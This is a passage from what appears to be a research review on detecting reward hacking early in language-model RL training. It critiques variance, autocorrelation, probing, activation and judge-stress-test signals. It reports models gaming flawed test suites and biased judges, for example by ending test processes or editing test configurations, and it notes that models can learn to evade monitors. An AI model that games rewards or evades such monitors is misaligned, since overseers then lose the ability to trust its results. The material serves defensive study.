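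Prime Intellect measured the variance of the hidden reward within groups as use of the planted word "silver" spread. The share of answers containing the word stayed near zero, then rose to about 50% over roughly 20 steps. In every run where hacking emerged, the variance peaked within two steps of this takeoff, when the word appeared in 34% to 58% of answers. It then fell to zero as nearly every answer included the word. The peak therefore marks the onset and gives no useful lead time.

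Within a step, the variance for a yes-or-no exploit is p(1 − p), where p is the hack rate, so it contains no information that the hack rate doesn't. An alarm could be set to go off earlier in the rise, say at a variance of 0.05, but it would be exactly the same as an alarm set to a hack rate of 5.3%.

A developer who doesn't know the exploit can't compute its variance and has to use the variance of the whole proxy reward. If honest attempts pass the tests 30% of the time and the hack rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the variance of a pass-or-fail reward rises by 1.2%, while the sampling error on 256 rollouts is over 5%. If honest attempts pass 70% of the time, the variance falls as the exploit spreads. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) makes the more general point that stable movements in other directions can mask the signal when a measurement isn't aligned with the direction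 in which a system is losing stability.

Some monitoring software already relies on reward variance. By default, the detector described in rlwatch's *reward hacking* documentation warns when the variance reaches three times its baseline and treats six times as critical. If the reward is pass or fail, its variance can't exceed 0.25, so it can triple only if the baseline pass rate is below about 9% or above about 91%. With a baseline pass rate of 30%, hacking could never trigger the warning. With a baseline of 2%, the warning would trigger once hacks made up about 4% of rollouts, which is useful because exploits spread fastest on very hard tasks. However, it would also trigger if the model legitimately improved from 2% to a little over 6%.

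*What Broke & Why* recommends watching for the opposite change, a collapse in the standard deviation of reward toward zero. According to its guide for practitioners, most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. The collapse makes sense as a warning that learning is about to stall, but an exploit causes it only after taking over, as the word "silver" did.

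### Autocorrelation disappears in the sampling noise

Rare exploits produce too few hacks per step for a reliable autocorrelation. At a hack rate of 0.1%, 256 rollouts contain 0.26 hacks on average, so most steps have none. Suppose the true rate varies around 0.1% with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9. Sampling adds independent noise with a variance of p(1 − p)/256, and the measured autocorrelation is

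0.9 × 0.0005² / (0.0005² + 0.001 × 0.999/256) ≈ 0.05.

A true autocorrelation of 0.5 would appear as 0.03. Telling 0.5 from 0.9 at two standard errors would require two windows of almost 14,000 steps each, far longer than most runs in this literature. Pooling ten steps at a time raises the measured value for the same process to about 0.17, but 100 pooled measurements take 1,000 steps.

Sampling noise can also create a false signal. In the next table, the true autocorrelation is always 0.9 and the standard deviation of the true rate is always half the rate, so there is no critical slowing down to detect.

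| Hack rate | Average hacks per step | Measured autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 12.8 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 25.6 | 0.79 |

The measured autocorrelation rises steeply only because hacks become frequent enough to measure. An alarm set at an autocorrelation of 0.7 would go off at a hack rate of about 5%, but it would not indicate critical slowing down.

Detrending doesn't solve this, and in a live run it can add another error. A monitor has only past data, so it might subtract the average of the last 50 steps. If the exploit rate grows by 5% per step, that average is only about 37% of the current rate. The remainder is then mostly growth, which makes its successive values strongly correlated.

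### Would a retreat and return count as flickering?

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang describe models that retreated from hacking and later returned to it. This does not appear to be flickering, because each run returned to hacking only once and every seed followed the same sequence, whereas jumps caused by chance should come at different times in different runs. The second exploit also differed from the first, so the models never returned to their earlier hacking state.

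Wu and Tang's observations are better described as one exploit failing and another replacing it than as flickering. The early failures could still serve as a warning, because a model that tries to rig its tests may later learn to do it well. But such attempts would be direct evidence of hacking, and using them as a warning wouldn't require any theory of flickering.

A policy is unlikely to flicker between mostly hacking and mostly honest work, because each training update is small. If the odds of a hack grow by 5% per step, the hack rate takes more than 90 steps to rise from 1% to 50%, and it would take about as long to fall back. Successive rollouts can alternate between hacking and honest work much faster, but a stable policy with a hack rate of 30% also produces that pattern.

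A test for two peaks in the rewards provides little evidence about flickering, because a pass-or-fail reward has two peaks whenever some honest attempts pass and others fail. rlwatch includes one such test, Hartigan's dip test, alongside its variance check.

### A claim of 100% precision

*Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming* (Chauhan, 2025) makes the boldest claim for these methods, that an alarm can warn of reward hacking 700 to 2,800 steps ahead with 100% precision. The alarm tracks the hack rate at each of five difficulty levels, detrends it, and goes off when the lag-1 autocorrelation in a sliding window exceeds 0.7. The report compares outcome supervision, which rewards final answers, with process supervision, which rewards individual reasoning steps, and with two mixtures of them.

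| Supervision | Levels with an onset | Onset steps | Flagged in advance | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 3 of 5 | 1,100; 1,500; 2,200 | 1 | 700 |
| Process | 1 of 5 | 8,000 | 1 | 2,600 |
| Hybrid | 3 of 5 | 2,500; 3,000; 4,500 | 3 | 1,833 |
| Adaptive | 1 of 5 | 5,000 | 1 | 2,800 |

The reported figures cover 20 series, 8 of which had an onset. The alarm flagged 6 of those 8 and gave no false alarms in the other 12 series. With so few series, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence, and the true precision as low as 61%. These limits assume that the series are independent, but the five difficulty levels under each type of supervision probably share a model. That would leave only four separate runs and make the limits wider.

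The alarm also missed the most serious case, the hardest problems under outcome supervision, where hacking began earliest and reached a rate of 50.6%. Under that supervision, it flagged only the second-hardest problems.

Chauhan doesn't say whether the hack-rate curves come from training runs or a simulation. Chauhan labels one result from this study as real training, a comparison of reward variance in a 50-step run of Qwen2.5-1.5B. That run can't have produced the curves, because the earliest onset in the table is at step 1,100 and the curves extend to step 10,000. The "real" label on that result suggests that the curves are simulated, but this is only an inference.

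Chauhan's report also describes 24 GRPO runs of 3,000 steps each that could have tested the alarm, but it gives no alarm results for them. In these runs, true performance began to decline at around step 1,500 to 1,667 under all eight types of supervision. This nearly constant timing is hard to reconcile with the first study, where the type of supervision moved the onset by thousands of steps or prevented it.

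The report also doesn't compare the alarm with a simple threshold on the hack rate. The alarm already requires someone to identify hacks, and sampling noise alone can push the measured autocorrelation past 0.7 as hacks become more common. Without that comparison, even six correct alarms in real training wouldn't show that critical slowing down caused them.

### Tests on other kinds of neural-network training

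No other published study appears to test variance or autocorrelation as an early warning of reward hacking. Related studies cover grokking, loss spikes and collapses in RL. Several have found signals that appear before these events, but far fewer have shown that the signals are absent from runs where no such event occurs.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) shows how hard it is to validate a warning signal. Its signal, the commutator defect, measures how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. On a language task called SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The study could detect a rise in the defect in 11 of them, and the rise always came before grokking. At the slowest learning rate, it came only 2.6% of the way to grokking. But only one run never grokked, which is too few to establish a false-alarm rate. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely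 Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) compared runs that grokked with runs that didn't, and found that the size of the defect separated them only in retrospect.

Similar doubts apply to a result in *Thermodynamic Weight Decay* (Pandey, 2026). The variance of attention logits, the raw scores that determine which tokens a model attends to, peaked before grokking in all 10 seeds on one task. This variance is measured across scores inside the model, so its peak isn't evidence that recovery from disturbances slows down. How useful the peak is as a warning also depends on how often it occurs in runs that never grok.

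*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) links its forecast to slowing down. It models the time left until grokking as proportional to the 1.65th power of an entropy measure's distance from a threshold. Halving that distance cuts the remaining time to 32% of its previous value, so the measure speeds up as it nears the threshold. The formula does not describe recovery from disturbances, and it explained only about half of the variation in timing.

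Simple measurements have done well in tests that limited false alarms. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) looked for warnings of sudden loss spikes in small transformers trained on modular addition, choosing its warning rules on some runs and testing them on others. The minimum of the loss gave warning of all 23 spikes. Correlation dimension, a much more complex statistic from the study of chaotic systems, gave warning of 12 when applied to the gradient norm.

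The closest case to reward hacking comes from *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), which trained language-model agents with GRPO and rewarded them for accurate predictions. The agents learned to be predictable, and their performance on the real task collapsed. A combined alarm went off only when entropy had declined, the prediction score was at least 0.95 and episodes ran to nearly their maximum length. With thresholds set on four earlier collapses, it flagged three new ones 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. One false alarm in 11 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 36%. All three conditions track levels or trends, and none requires growing fluctuations.

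Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, reports that a probe of the model's internal spectrum gave warnings 34,200 steps ahead in existing grokking runs. In a preregistered follow-up, the probe gave false alarms in new runs where the ability couldn't emerge, because it had mostly been detecting the intervention that changed the timing of grokking. Tests on reward hacking face the same serious risk, since experimenters often trigger the hacking by changing the reward.

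### How to score an alarm

A useful score for a warning signal includes at least its lead time, the share of onsets it catches and the chance of a false alarm over a whole honest run. Accuracy without lead time can mislead, as Howe shows with 30 small language models. A rule based on the training loss was as accurate as one based on an internal precursor at ranking the models by when they would learn to continue repeated sequences. But the loss rule gave a median warning of 50 steps, compared with 975 for the precursor rule, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

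The S-shaped run from the first section, which reaches 50% hacking at step 200, can serve as a test case. Suppose a developer counts hacks in each batch of 256 rollouts with a detector that wrongly marks 0.1% of honest rollouts. Suppose also that each training run lasts 500 steps and that 10% of runs develop hacking like this. The developer chooses how many marked rollouts in one step trigger the alarm.

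| Marked rollouts needed | Median alarm step | Lead time before 50% hacking | Honest runs with a false alarm | Alarmed runs that are hacking runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76 | 124 | 69% | 14% |
| 4 | 95 | 105 | 7% | 61% |
| 5 | 105 | 95 | 0.4% | 97% |

The alarm at three marked rollouts goes off by mistake in only about 0.2% of honest steps, but over 500 steps this produces a false alarm in more than two thirds of honest runs. Requiring five marked rollouts removes nearly all the false alarms but shortens the lead time by 29 steps.

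Counting hacks gives 95 steps of warning before hacking becomes dominant, and a more sophisticated indicator has to beat that. Under the assumptions used earlier, the autocorrelation alarm at 0.7 would go off only once the hack rate reached about 5%. The run reaches that rate at step 142, which leaves at most 58 steps of warning, and the sliding window would delay the alarm further.

Low base rates also reduce the precision of real forecasts. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) used measurements from one checkpoint to predict whether the answer to a given prompt would show reward hacking at the next. A hack was defined as a higher proxy reward and a lower judge score. The AUROC was 0.82, but only 6.6% of test cases were hacks and precision was 17%. These rates imply that the forecast caught 30 of 38 hacks and gave 150 false alarms. Precision on a new training run could be even lower, because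 Abahana split the data at random and the same prompts and runs could appear on both sides of the split.

The same arithmetic applies to Chauhan's alarm. About 27% of alarms would be correct if only 10% of runs hacked, rather than the 40% of reported series that had an onset, and the false-alarm rate were 22%, the highest the data allow.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The most informative experiment would start with the conditions most favorable to critical slowing down. Prime Intellect's setup is a good base because the exploit is a single word and a 100-step run of a 1-billion-parameter model costs about $0.64. Suppose the hidden reward has weight w, the visible reward has weight 1 − w, and using the planted word fails one of nine equally weighted visible checks. Using the word then loses (1 − w)/9 in visible reward and gains w in hidden reward, so it raises the total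 once w passes 0.1. Raising w slowly from 0.02 to 0.18 would take honest behavior through a known transcritical bifurcation. A few supervised examples containing the word, added to every batch, would act as the imported cases.

The experiment also needs comparison runs:

- runs with w at 0.18 from the first step, where hacking should spread without any slowing down;
- runs in which w rises in the same way but stops at 0.08, so that honest behavior weakens but stays stable;
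- runs with no hidden reward, where the visible task gradually starts to call for the word.

The last group matters because a behavior can become more common for reasons other than reward hacking. Howe built a similar test and found that the internal precursor, which had given no false alarms before, gave a false alarm in each of the 10 runs where the precursor was useful for something else.

Experimenters could measure recovery directly instead of inferring it from noise. At several values of w, they would copy the model, fine-tune the copy until the word is twice as common, then resume RL with w fixed and time how long the word's frequency takes to return to its earlier level. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) uses similar controlled disturbances to study how RL and language-model training become unstable. If recovery takes no longer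 as w approaches 0.1, the theory doesn't describe this kind of training, and there's no reason to look for its signals in the logs.

If the return does take longer, the next step is to test whether the slowdown can be detected in ordinary logs. The experimenters would compute variance and autocorrelation from the usual 256 rollouts, and again from several thousand extra rollouts per measurement. A signal that appears only in the larger samples would be real but would take much more compute to use.

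Researchers should choose all thresholds on one set of runs, freeze them, and apply them once to new runs for the final score. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 5% takes at least 59 runs without an onset, even if none of them triggers a false alarm. At Prime Intellect's price, 120 runs of 1,000 steps would cost about $770, not counting the extra rollouts. Researchers should compare every indicator with a plain hack count and the slope of the log-odds, setting each alarm to the same false-alarm rate. Autocorrelation or variance would be worth adding to a monitor only if it gave more lead time than both the count and the slope.

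## Signals that measure the exploit or its precursors directly

Counting hacks gives no warning until the model has begun to hack, and it misses any exploit that nobody has learned to recognize. Researchers have tried to get around these limits by questioning the model about exploits, estimating how likely it is to produce one, reading its internal activations, testing the judge that scores it, and searching its training logs for suspicious changes.

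### Questioning the model at each checkpoint

Beigi and colleagues call their signal PRIME, for Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct against incomplete test suites that a program could beat by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, ending the test process early, or changing the test configuration file.

At each checkpoint, the model received the same programming problems, each with a finished solution. It was asked whether the solution solves the task, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and whether there is a concrete way it could pass the tests despite failing the task. Two other language models graded each answer from 0 to 5. Because the solutions never changed, any change in the grades had to come from the model.

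| Ability | Step at which its score passed 0.25 | Lead over hacking (step 164) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether the solution is right | 27 | 137 |
| Predicting whether the tests would accept it | 47 | 117 |
| Explaining how it could exploit the tests | 103 | 61 |

The longest lead is less impressive because graders rewarded a clear, well-argued verdict on the solution, whether or not the verdict was right. At step 40, the model's reasoning still defended 82% of the hacks in the fixed set as correct solutions. The early rise therefore mainly shows that the model had begun to give confident verdicts, which it could also learn from training without reward hacking. Explaining how a program gets past the tests is more specific to hacking.

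The combined PRIME score is the share of the fixed hacks for which all three grades are at least 4. It is about 15% for an honest model. During training it passed 35% near step 124, about 40 steps before the onset of hacking, and leveled off near 77%. Beigi and colleagues call the 35% threshold descriptive, and they found the same order of events at nearby thresholds.

Simply counting hacks might have worked as well on these averaged curves. The hack rate was 25% at step 164 and about 40% at step 180, so the odds of a hack doubled in 16 steps. If the odds had grown at the same pace earlier, the hack rate would have been around 4% to 6% at step 124, and an alarm set at 5% would have gone off at about the same time as the combined score.

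Better evidence for PRIME comes from comparing checkpoints with similar hack rates. Beigi and colleagues sorted 200 pre-onset checkpoints by hack rate and combined score, then looked up each one's hack rate 20 steps later.

| Combined score now | Hack rate now below 5% | Hack rate now 5% to 15% | Hack rate now 15% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

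Among checkpoints with the same current hack rate, those with higher scores hacked more later. Checkpoints that showed little hacking but had high scores later reached a hack rate of 37%, while those already hacking but with low scores reached only 25%, so ranking by hack count would have put the two groups in the wrong order.

When the hack rate rose from below 5% to 37% in 20 steps, the odds of a hack grew at least elevenfold, much faster than on the averaged curve. Individual runs probably switch to hacking more abruptly than their average does, and a hack count gives the least warning when the switch is abrupt.

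The table divides 200 checkpoints among nine cells, and neighboring checkpoints from one run are far from independent. It also covers only checkpoints that came before an onset, so it can't show how often high scores appear in runs where reward hacking never begins. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for such runs.

The score may need a new threshold for each model. Llama 3 8B Instruct ended training with a combined score of 82%, the highest in a comparison of model types, but hacked in only 48% of rollouts. The main 14-billion-parameter model scored 78% and hacked in 65%. PRIME measures whether a model can explain an exploit it is shown, and a capable model may be able to explain an exploit it doesn't use.

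Asking the model directly revealed more than reading its reasoning during training. About a third of the exploit explanations it gave when asked were missing from its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working toward an answer.

Beigi and colleagues also looked for the three abilities in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Signs of them appeared there at steps 22, 43 and 96, slightly before the model's answers changed. But the researchers built the activation measure from answers at step 200, well after the onset, so a developer could use it only on a later run. Nobody has tested whether it would transfer to one.

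### Relapse after the reward is fixed

In PRIME's most informative experiment, Beigi and colleagues copied the model after hacking had set in, at about step 180, and continued training the copies on different rewards. At the time of copying, the hack rate was near 40% and the combined score was near 74%.

One copy received the true reward from the complete test suite. Its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while the share of programs that passed both test suites recovered toward 49%. The combined score stayed near 73%. After 80 steps, the researchers switched this copy back to the flawed reward. Its hack rate reached 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

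The reported 7.5-fold acceleration isn't quite a fair comparison, because the relapse started from a hack rate of 3%, whereas the original run first had to reach that rate. Extending the averaged curve backward again suggests that the first climb from 3% to 25% took between 44 and 55 steps. On that rough estimate, the model relapsed about twice as fast as it first learned to hack over the same range.

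The behavior was therefore easy to reverse, but the model could still relearn it quickly. This looks like memory, not hysteresis in the sense of two stable behaviors under one reward, because hacking disappeared soon after the reward changed. A developer who finds hacking late might do better to return to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread than to keep training the same model on a corrected reward, although the experiment didn't compare the two.

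A high combined score after the repair correctly indicated that the model could relapse, but it couldn't show when a relapse was starting because it was already far above the 35% threshold.

It is less clear whether the retained ability caused the fast relapse, because Beigi and colleagues re-exposed only the copy trained on the true reward to the flawed reward. The most useful comparison would be with another copy, which received random rewards and whose combined score dropped from 74% to about 15% in 70 steps. If the retained ability matters, that copy should relapse more slowly.

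In three further copies, they closed two of the three loopholes. The models moved to the remaining exploit, which made up 85% to 91% of their hacks. The score for explaining that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use did. This is a shorter warning than in the original run, but it shows that the signal can respond when a model changes exploits.

### Estimating the probability of a rare exploit

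A model that can explain an exploit may not be likely to use it. Measuring that likelihood directly takes a huge number of samples when the exploit is rare. Importance sampling needs fewer because it draws from another distribution in which the exploit is more common, then corrects for the difference. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits Wu and Hilton (2025) with formalizing the problem for language models.

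EleutherAI applied the method to the opening words of a model's reasoning. For one problem and m sampled openings, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/m) Σᵢ Eᵢ · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ).

Here yᵢ is an opening written by a second model, the donor, which writes it with probability q(yᵢ). The model under study would write the same opening by itself with probability p(yᵢ). It continues from the donor's opening, and Eᵢ is 1 if it uses the exploit and 0 otherwise. EleutherAI then averages over problems.

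Suppose a model starts to reason about an exploit once in a million attempts, and carries it out in 40% of those cases. The donor starts to reason about it half the time. Out of 100 openings from the donor, about 50 concern the exploit and 20 lead to it. Each of the 20 gets a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, and averaging over all 100 openings gives an estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is the true probability. Direct sampling would take 2.5 million attempts on average to find one case.

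The method fails if the donor misses the model's usual route to the exploit. Suppose the same model also reaches the exploit once in 10,000 attempts after an ordinary opening that the donor almost never writes. The true rate is then about 250 times the likely estimate.

To get suitable openings, EleutherAI used a technique it calls reasoning interpolation. It fine-tuned a copy of the model, the donor, on problems paired with exploits, with no reasoning in between, and then let the donor reason before answering. The donor's reasoning leaned toward exploits but still resembled the original model's style. Its five-word openings led to exploits in 4.1% of cases, compared with 0.5% for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The original model was also far more likely to write the donor's openings than Claude's.

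EleutherAI tested the estimates while fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on examples of other exploits.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. They also fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the measured rate rose by half. The last two estimates exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability. A developer couldn't use these estimates to certify that a run is safe.

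Much of the error arose because many of the model's early exploits were accidental, while the donor's openings tested for deliberate hacking. At checkpoint 15, the model was producing bad code that happened to satisfy a flawed checker, and 62.5% of its exploits followed reasoning that contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, that share had fallen to 17%.

Even so, the trend in the estimates predicted which exploits would become common. For each type, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from early checkpoints and used its slope to forecast whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%. The AUROC was 0.90 with data up to about checkpoint 6 and 1.00 with data up to about checkpoint 14, where all 6 cases that exceeded 10% ranked above all 10 that did not. When Claude wrote the openings, the AUROC at the later cutoff was 0.52, about what guessing would give.

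The average exploit rate passed 10% somewhere between checkpoints 44 and 76, so the perfect forecast came at least 30 training steps earlier. EleutherAI's comparison didn't include a plain count of exploits. A count would have been useless for four exploit types that never appeared in the samples before checkpoint 25, and importance sampling can help most in those cases.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems because eight of the ten negative cases came from control models that had never trained on exploits, and these are easy to tell apart from a model trained to exploit. The exploit-trained model supplied six positives and two negatives, and a random ranking would put both negatives last 1 time in 28. EleutherAI raises the same concern about its result.

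This was also supervised fine-tuning rather than RL. Every batch contained example exploits, so training pushed the model toward exploiting from the first step. In RL, the estimate might stay flat until the model happens to sample an exploit and earn a reward for it, so its early trend would give no warning.

### Does the shortcut direction lead?

PRIME and importance sampling both start from examples of the exploits they are meant to detect. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang) instead builds a signal from pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. In each pair, one sentence describes taking a shortcut, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem because the metric rewards closures, and the other describes doing the work properly.

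They fed 60 such pairs through the model and recorded its activations, h⁺ for the shortcut sentence and h⁻ for the honest one. The average difference,

d = mean(h⁺ − h⁻),

is a direction in the model's activation space. A rollout's shortcut score is the projection of its activations onto d.

The score separated hacking rollouts from the rest with an AUROC of 97%, compared with 51% to 57% for directions for verbosity, formality and code style. The average score also rose during training as models learned to rewrite their tests, and it stayed flat in runs where they couldn't change the tests. RL barely changed the direction used to compute the score, so a developer could compute that direction once from the starting model.

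Wu and Tang show that the score tracks hacking closely, but they don't measure a lead time. If it does no more than separate the two kinds of rollout, its average can't lead the hack rate. With a hack rate of H, the average score is

s_honest + H · (s_hack − s_honest),

where s_honest and s_hack are the average scores of the two groups. As long as those two averages stay fixed, the overall average rises only when H does. A genuine lead would require the scores of honest rollouts to rise before the model starts to hack, which one could check by plotting them separately over time.

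The average is also less sensitive than a count. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 97% means their averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. In a batch of 256 rollouts, the overall average would not rise by three standard errors until the hack rate reached about 7%.

The shortcut direction's main advantage is that it might react to an exploit nobody has anticipated. Wu and Tang built it without using any hacks, but they needed labeled hacks to learn that it worked better than similar directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. A developer facing an unknown exploit would have to trust that the shortcut direction is again the best choice.

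*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of hacking often appear in the model's activations before they appear in the finished answer. This helps to stop a single bad answer, but the warning comes only some words ahead within one response, and it doesn't show how many training steps remain before hacking becomes common.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at the weights instead. For each weight matrix, they compared the main direction of change from the start of training to step 20 with the main direction from the start to step 80. Their average similarity was around 0.8 in a clean run and about 0.2 lower in a hacking run. However, the hacking run's proxy reward had almost reached its ceiling by step 50, so a comparison at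 step 80 comes too late for a warning. Comparing earlier checkpoints might give an earlier warning.

### Stress-testing the judge's score

Where an AI judge provides the reward, a developer can test whether high scores depend on something that shouldn't matter, such as formatting. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) describes one such test, the Evaluator Stress Test, which makes two sets of altered copies of each answer. One set changes the format but keeps the meaning, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. The other changes the content but keeps the format. The judge then scores all the copies.

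Let Δ_format and Δ_content be the average drops in score from each kind of change. The test statistic is

G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The test flags an answer if G is above 0.6. In one of the paper's examples, a good summary loses 0.08 from format changes and 0.15 from content changes, so G is about 0.35 and the summary passes.

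The statistic G can fall outside its intended range of 0 to 1. In the paper's example of a gamed answer, the format drop is 0.31 and the content drop is −0.12, meaning that the judge preferred the altered content. G is then about 1.6, which still triggers the flag. If the content drop were −0.40, however, G would be negative, and the flag would miss an answer that depended even more on its format.

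Akter and colleagues tested a system that combines the stress test with two other detectors. They report a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6% on 1,200 human-labeled examples from language models, but these figures match their results for one setting, summaries judged by GPT-4. Several of their tables give slightly lower overall figures, with a precision of 71.7% and a recall of 75.2%.

The stress test alone works only for the kind of flaw it targets. It caught 76% of format-based gaming, but only 12% of answers that flattered the user's opinions, 14% of confident fabrications and 18% of invented citations. Changing the layout of an invented citation doesn't lower the judge's score for it. A second detector, which checks whether the judge's scores still agree with human ratings, caught 67% to 71% of these non-format cases.

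The system raised its alarm a median of 3 checkpoints (out of 10) before human raters noticed a decline in quality. In the summarization runs that the paper describes in detail, falling agreement between the judge and humans triggered the alarm, so this lead isn't strong evidence for the stress test. The lead also depends on defining onset as the point when people began to prefer the alternatives, and the answers could have been exploiting the judge for some time before that.

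During training, the system steps in when it flags more than 10% of the answers sampled at a checkpoint. Its headline precision and recall, together with the 17% gaming rate in the labeled examples, imply that it wrongly flags about 6% of honest answers. The flagged share would therefore reach 10%, on average, when about 6% of answers were gaming the judge. That is early enough to be useful, but a modest rise in false flags could also make the system step in.

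### Finding the onset in the logs

The Evaluator Stress Test requires a guess about what the judge overrates, but the detector in CHERRL, the environment with planted judge biases, has to discover the bias itself. Wang and colleagues gave this detector, an AI agent, the prompts, answers, proxy scores and grading criteria from a training run, but not the clean reward or any information about the planted bias. The agent could read samples from any step, run its own statistics and keep notes on its hypotheses.

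In its successful searches, the agent first compared answers from across the run and picked out a feature that had become more common, such as a stock closing phrase. It then measured how often the feature appeared at different steps, narrowed the search to the period when it spread, and reported an estimated starting point. The best version of the agent produced these estimates.

| Run | Reference onset (interval) | Agent's estimate | Error in steps |
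|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 7 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 5 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 16 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 82 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 6 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 4 |

The errors total 120 steps, 82 of them from the format run. The format bias spread gradually, and the agent's estimate falls inside its wide reference interval. Counting only the distance outside each interval reduces the total error to 11 steps. A simpler monitor, in which an AI model read a few samples of reasoning and answers from 16 fixed steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

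This is good evidence that an agent can locate an onset afterward, but it doesn't show that an agent can give early warning. The agent had the complete log and recognized the shortcut by comparing early answers with late ones, in which the shortcut was already common. For the run with an onset at step 116, an exploratory version with another model compared little more than the first and last checkpoints. It recognized the hacking but dated it to step 631, the end of the log.

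Measuring a real lead time would require showing the agent only the log up to the current step, repeating this throughout training, and recording when it first raised an alarm. At the reported cost of about 5 cents per search, checking a 500-step run every 10 steps would cost around $2.30. Each of the 50 searches could also raise a false alarm. All six runs in the evaluation contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a shortcut in a run without hacking. Testing it on the two CHERRL runs in which the planted bias never took hold would have been a natural first check.

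Locating the onset afterward still helps a developer choose which checkpoint to return to, and an error of 5 or 10 steps hardly matters for that choice. The agent also describes the shortcut it found, so developers can count the same exploit in other runs.

### Which signals need a known exploit

The next table compares the signals by what they need in advance and how much warning they have actually given.

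| Signal | Measured lead time | Must the exploit be known? | Evidence from honest training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | About 40 steps before a 25% hack rate | Yes, to build the fixed set of hacks | No false-alarm rate |
| Importance sampling | At least 30 steps before a 10% exploit rate, in supervised fine-tuning | Yes, to train the donor | Two control models, with no errors at the later cutoff |
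| Shortcut direction | None measured | No | Score stayed flat when models couldn't change the tests |
| Direction of weight changes | None, since the comparison came after the reward had nearly peaked | No, but it needs a clean run for comparison | Higher similarity in one clean run |
| Evaluator Stress Test with its companion detectors | 3 of 10 checkpoints before people noticed a decline | The stress test needs to know the type of flaw | About 6% of honest answers flagged |
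| Log-reading agent | None, because it works afterward | No | None |

PRIME and importance sampling are the only two signals that have been measured to give warning before the exploit itself appears, and both need examples of that exploit. No signal that works without examples has been shown to do this, so it is not yet known whether any signal can warn of a completely unexpected exploit.

This limits the value of the leads, because a developer who knows about an exploit can often fix the reward or count the exploit directly. PRIME and importance sampling would be most useful where the flaw is hard to remove, as when a judge gives self-praise higher scores, or where known exploits can serve as proxies for unknown ones. Some evidence supports the second use. When Beigi and colleagues tested their activation measures on a type of exploit left out of the fitting, the AUROC was between 0.81 and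 0.86. But all three of their exploits attacked the same kind of test suite, and an unexpected exploit might have much less in common with the known ones.

PRIME's questions don't name any exploit, so a developer could also ask them about the model's own highest-scoring programs. A growing share of answers describing a way around the tests would give the developer a reason to inspect those programs. This version wouldn't need a prepared set of hacks, but it would lose the main advantage of a fixed set, since the scores could change just because the programs did.

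Using any signal as a penalty during training can make it unreliable. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors.

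## Predicting the onset before a training run

Every signal in the previous section comes from a run that has already started. A forecast made beforehand would let a developer change the plan or skip the run. The most developed attempt is SimHack, a simulator that Deng and colleagues built to predict when half of all rollouts will be hacks. Each forecast applies to one recipe, which includes the starting model, the training problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem.

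### How SimHack simulates a run

SimHack tracks, without running a language model, the probabilities that a rollout on each problem is correct, a hack or something else. It stores these as two logits, one for correct answers and one for hacks, each measured relative to the third outcome. Training adds an offset Δ to each logit. Suppose the starting model solves a problem 20% of the time, hacks 0.1% of the time and otherwise fails. If training raises the hack offset from 0 to 3, the odds of a hack relative to a failure grow by a factor of e³, or about 20, and the hack rate rises to about 2%.

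Each simulated step works as follows:

1. The recipe determines which problems are in the batch.
2. For each of them, the simulator randomly draws correct, hacking and other rollouts according to the current probabilities.
3. It computes each rollout's advantage within its group, as GRPO does.
4. It updates the offsets of all problems, including those outside the batch.

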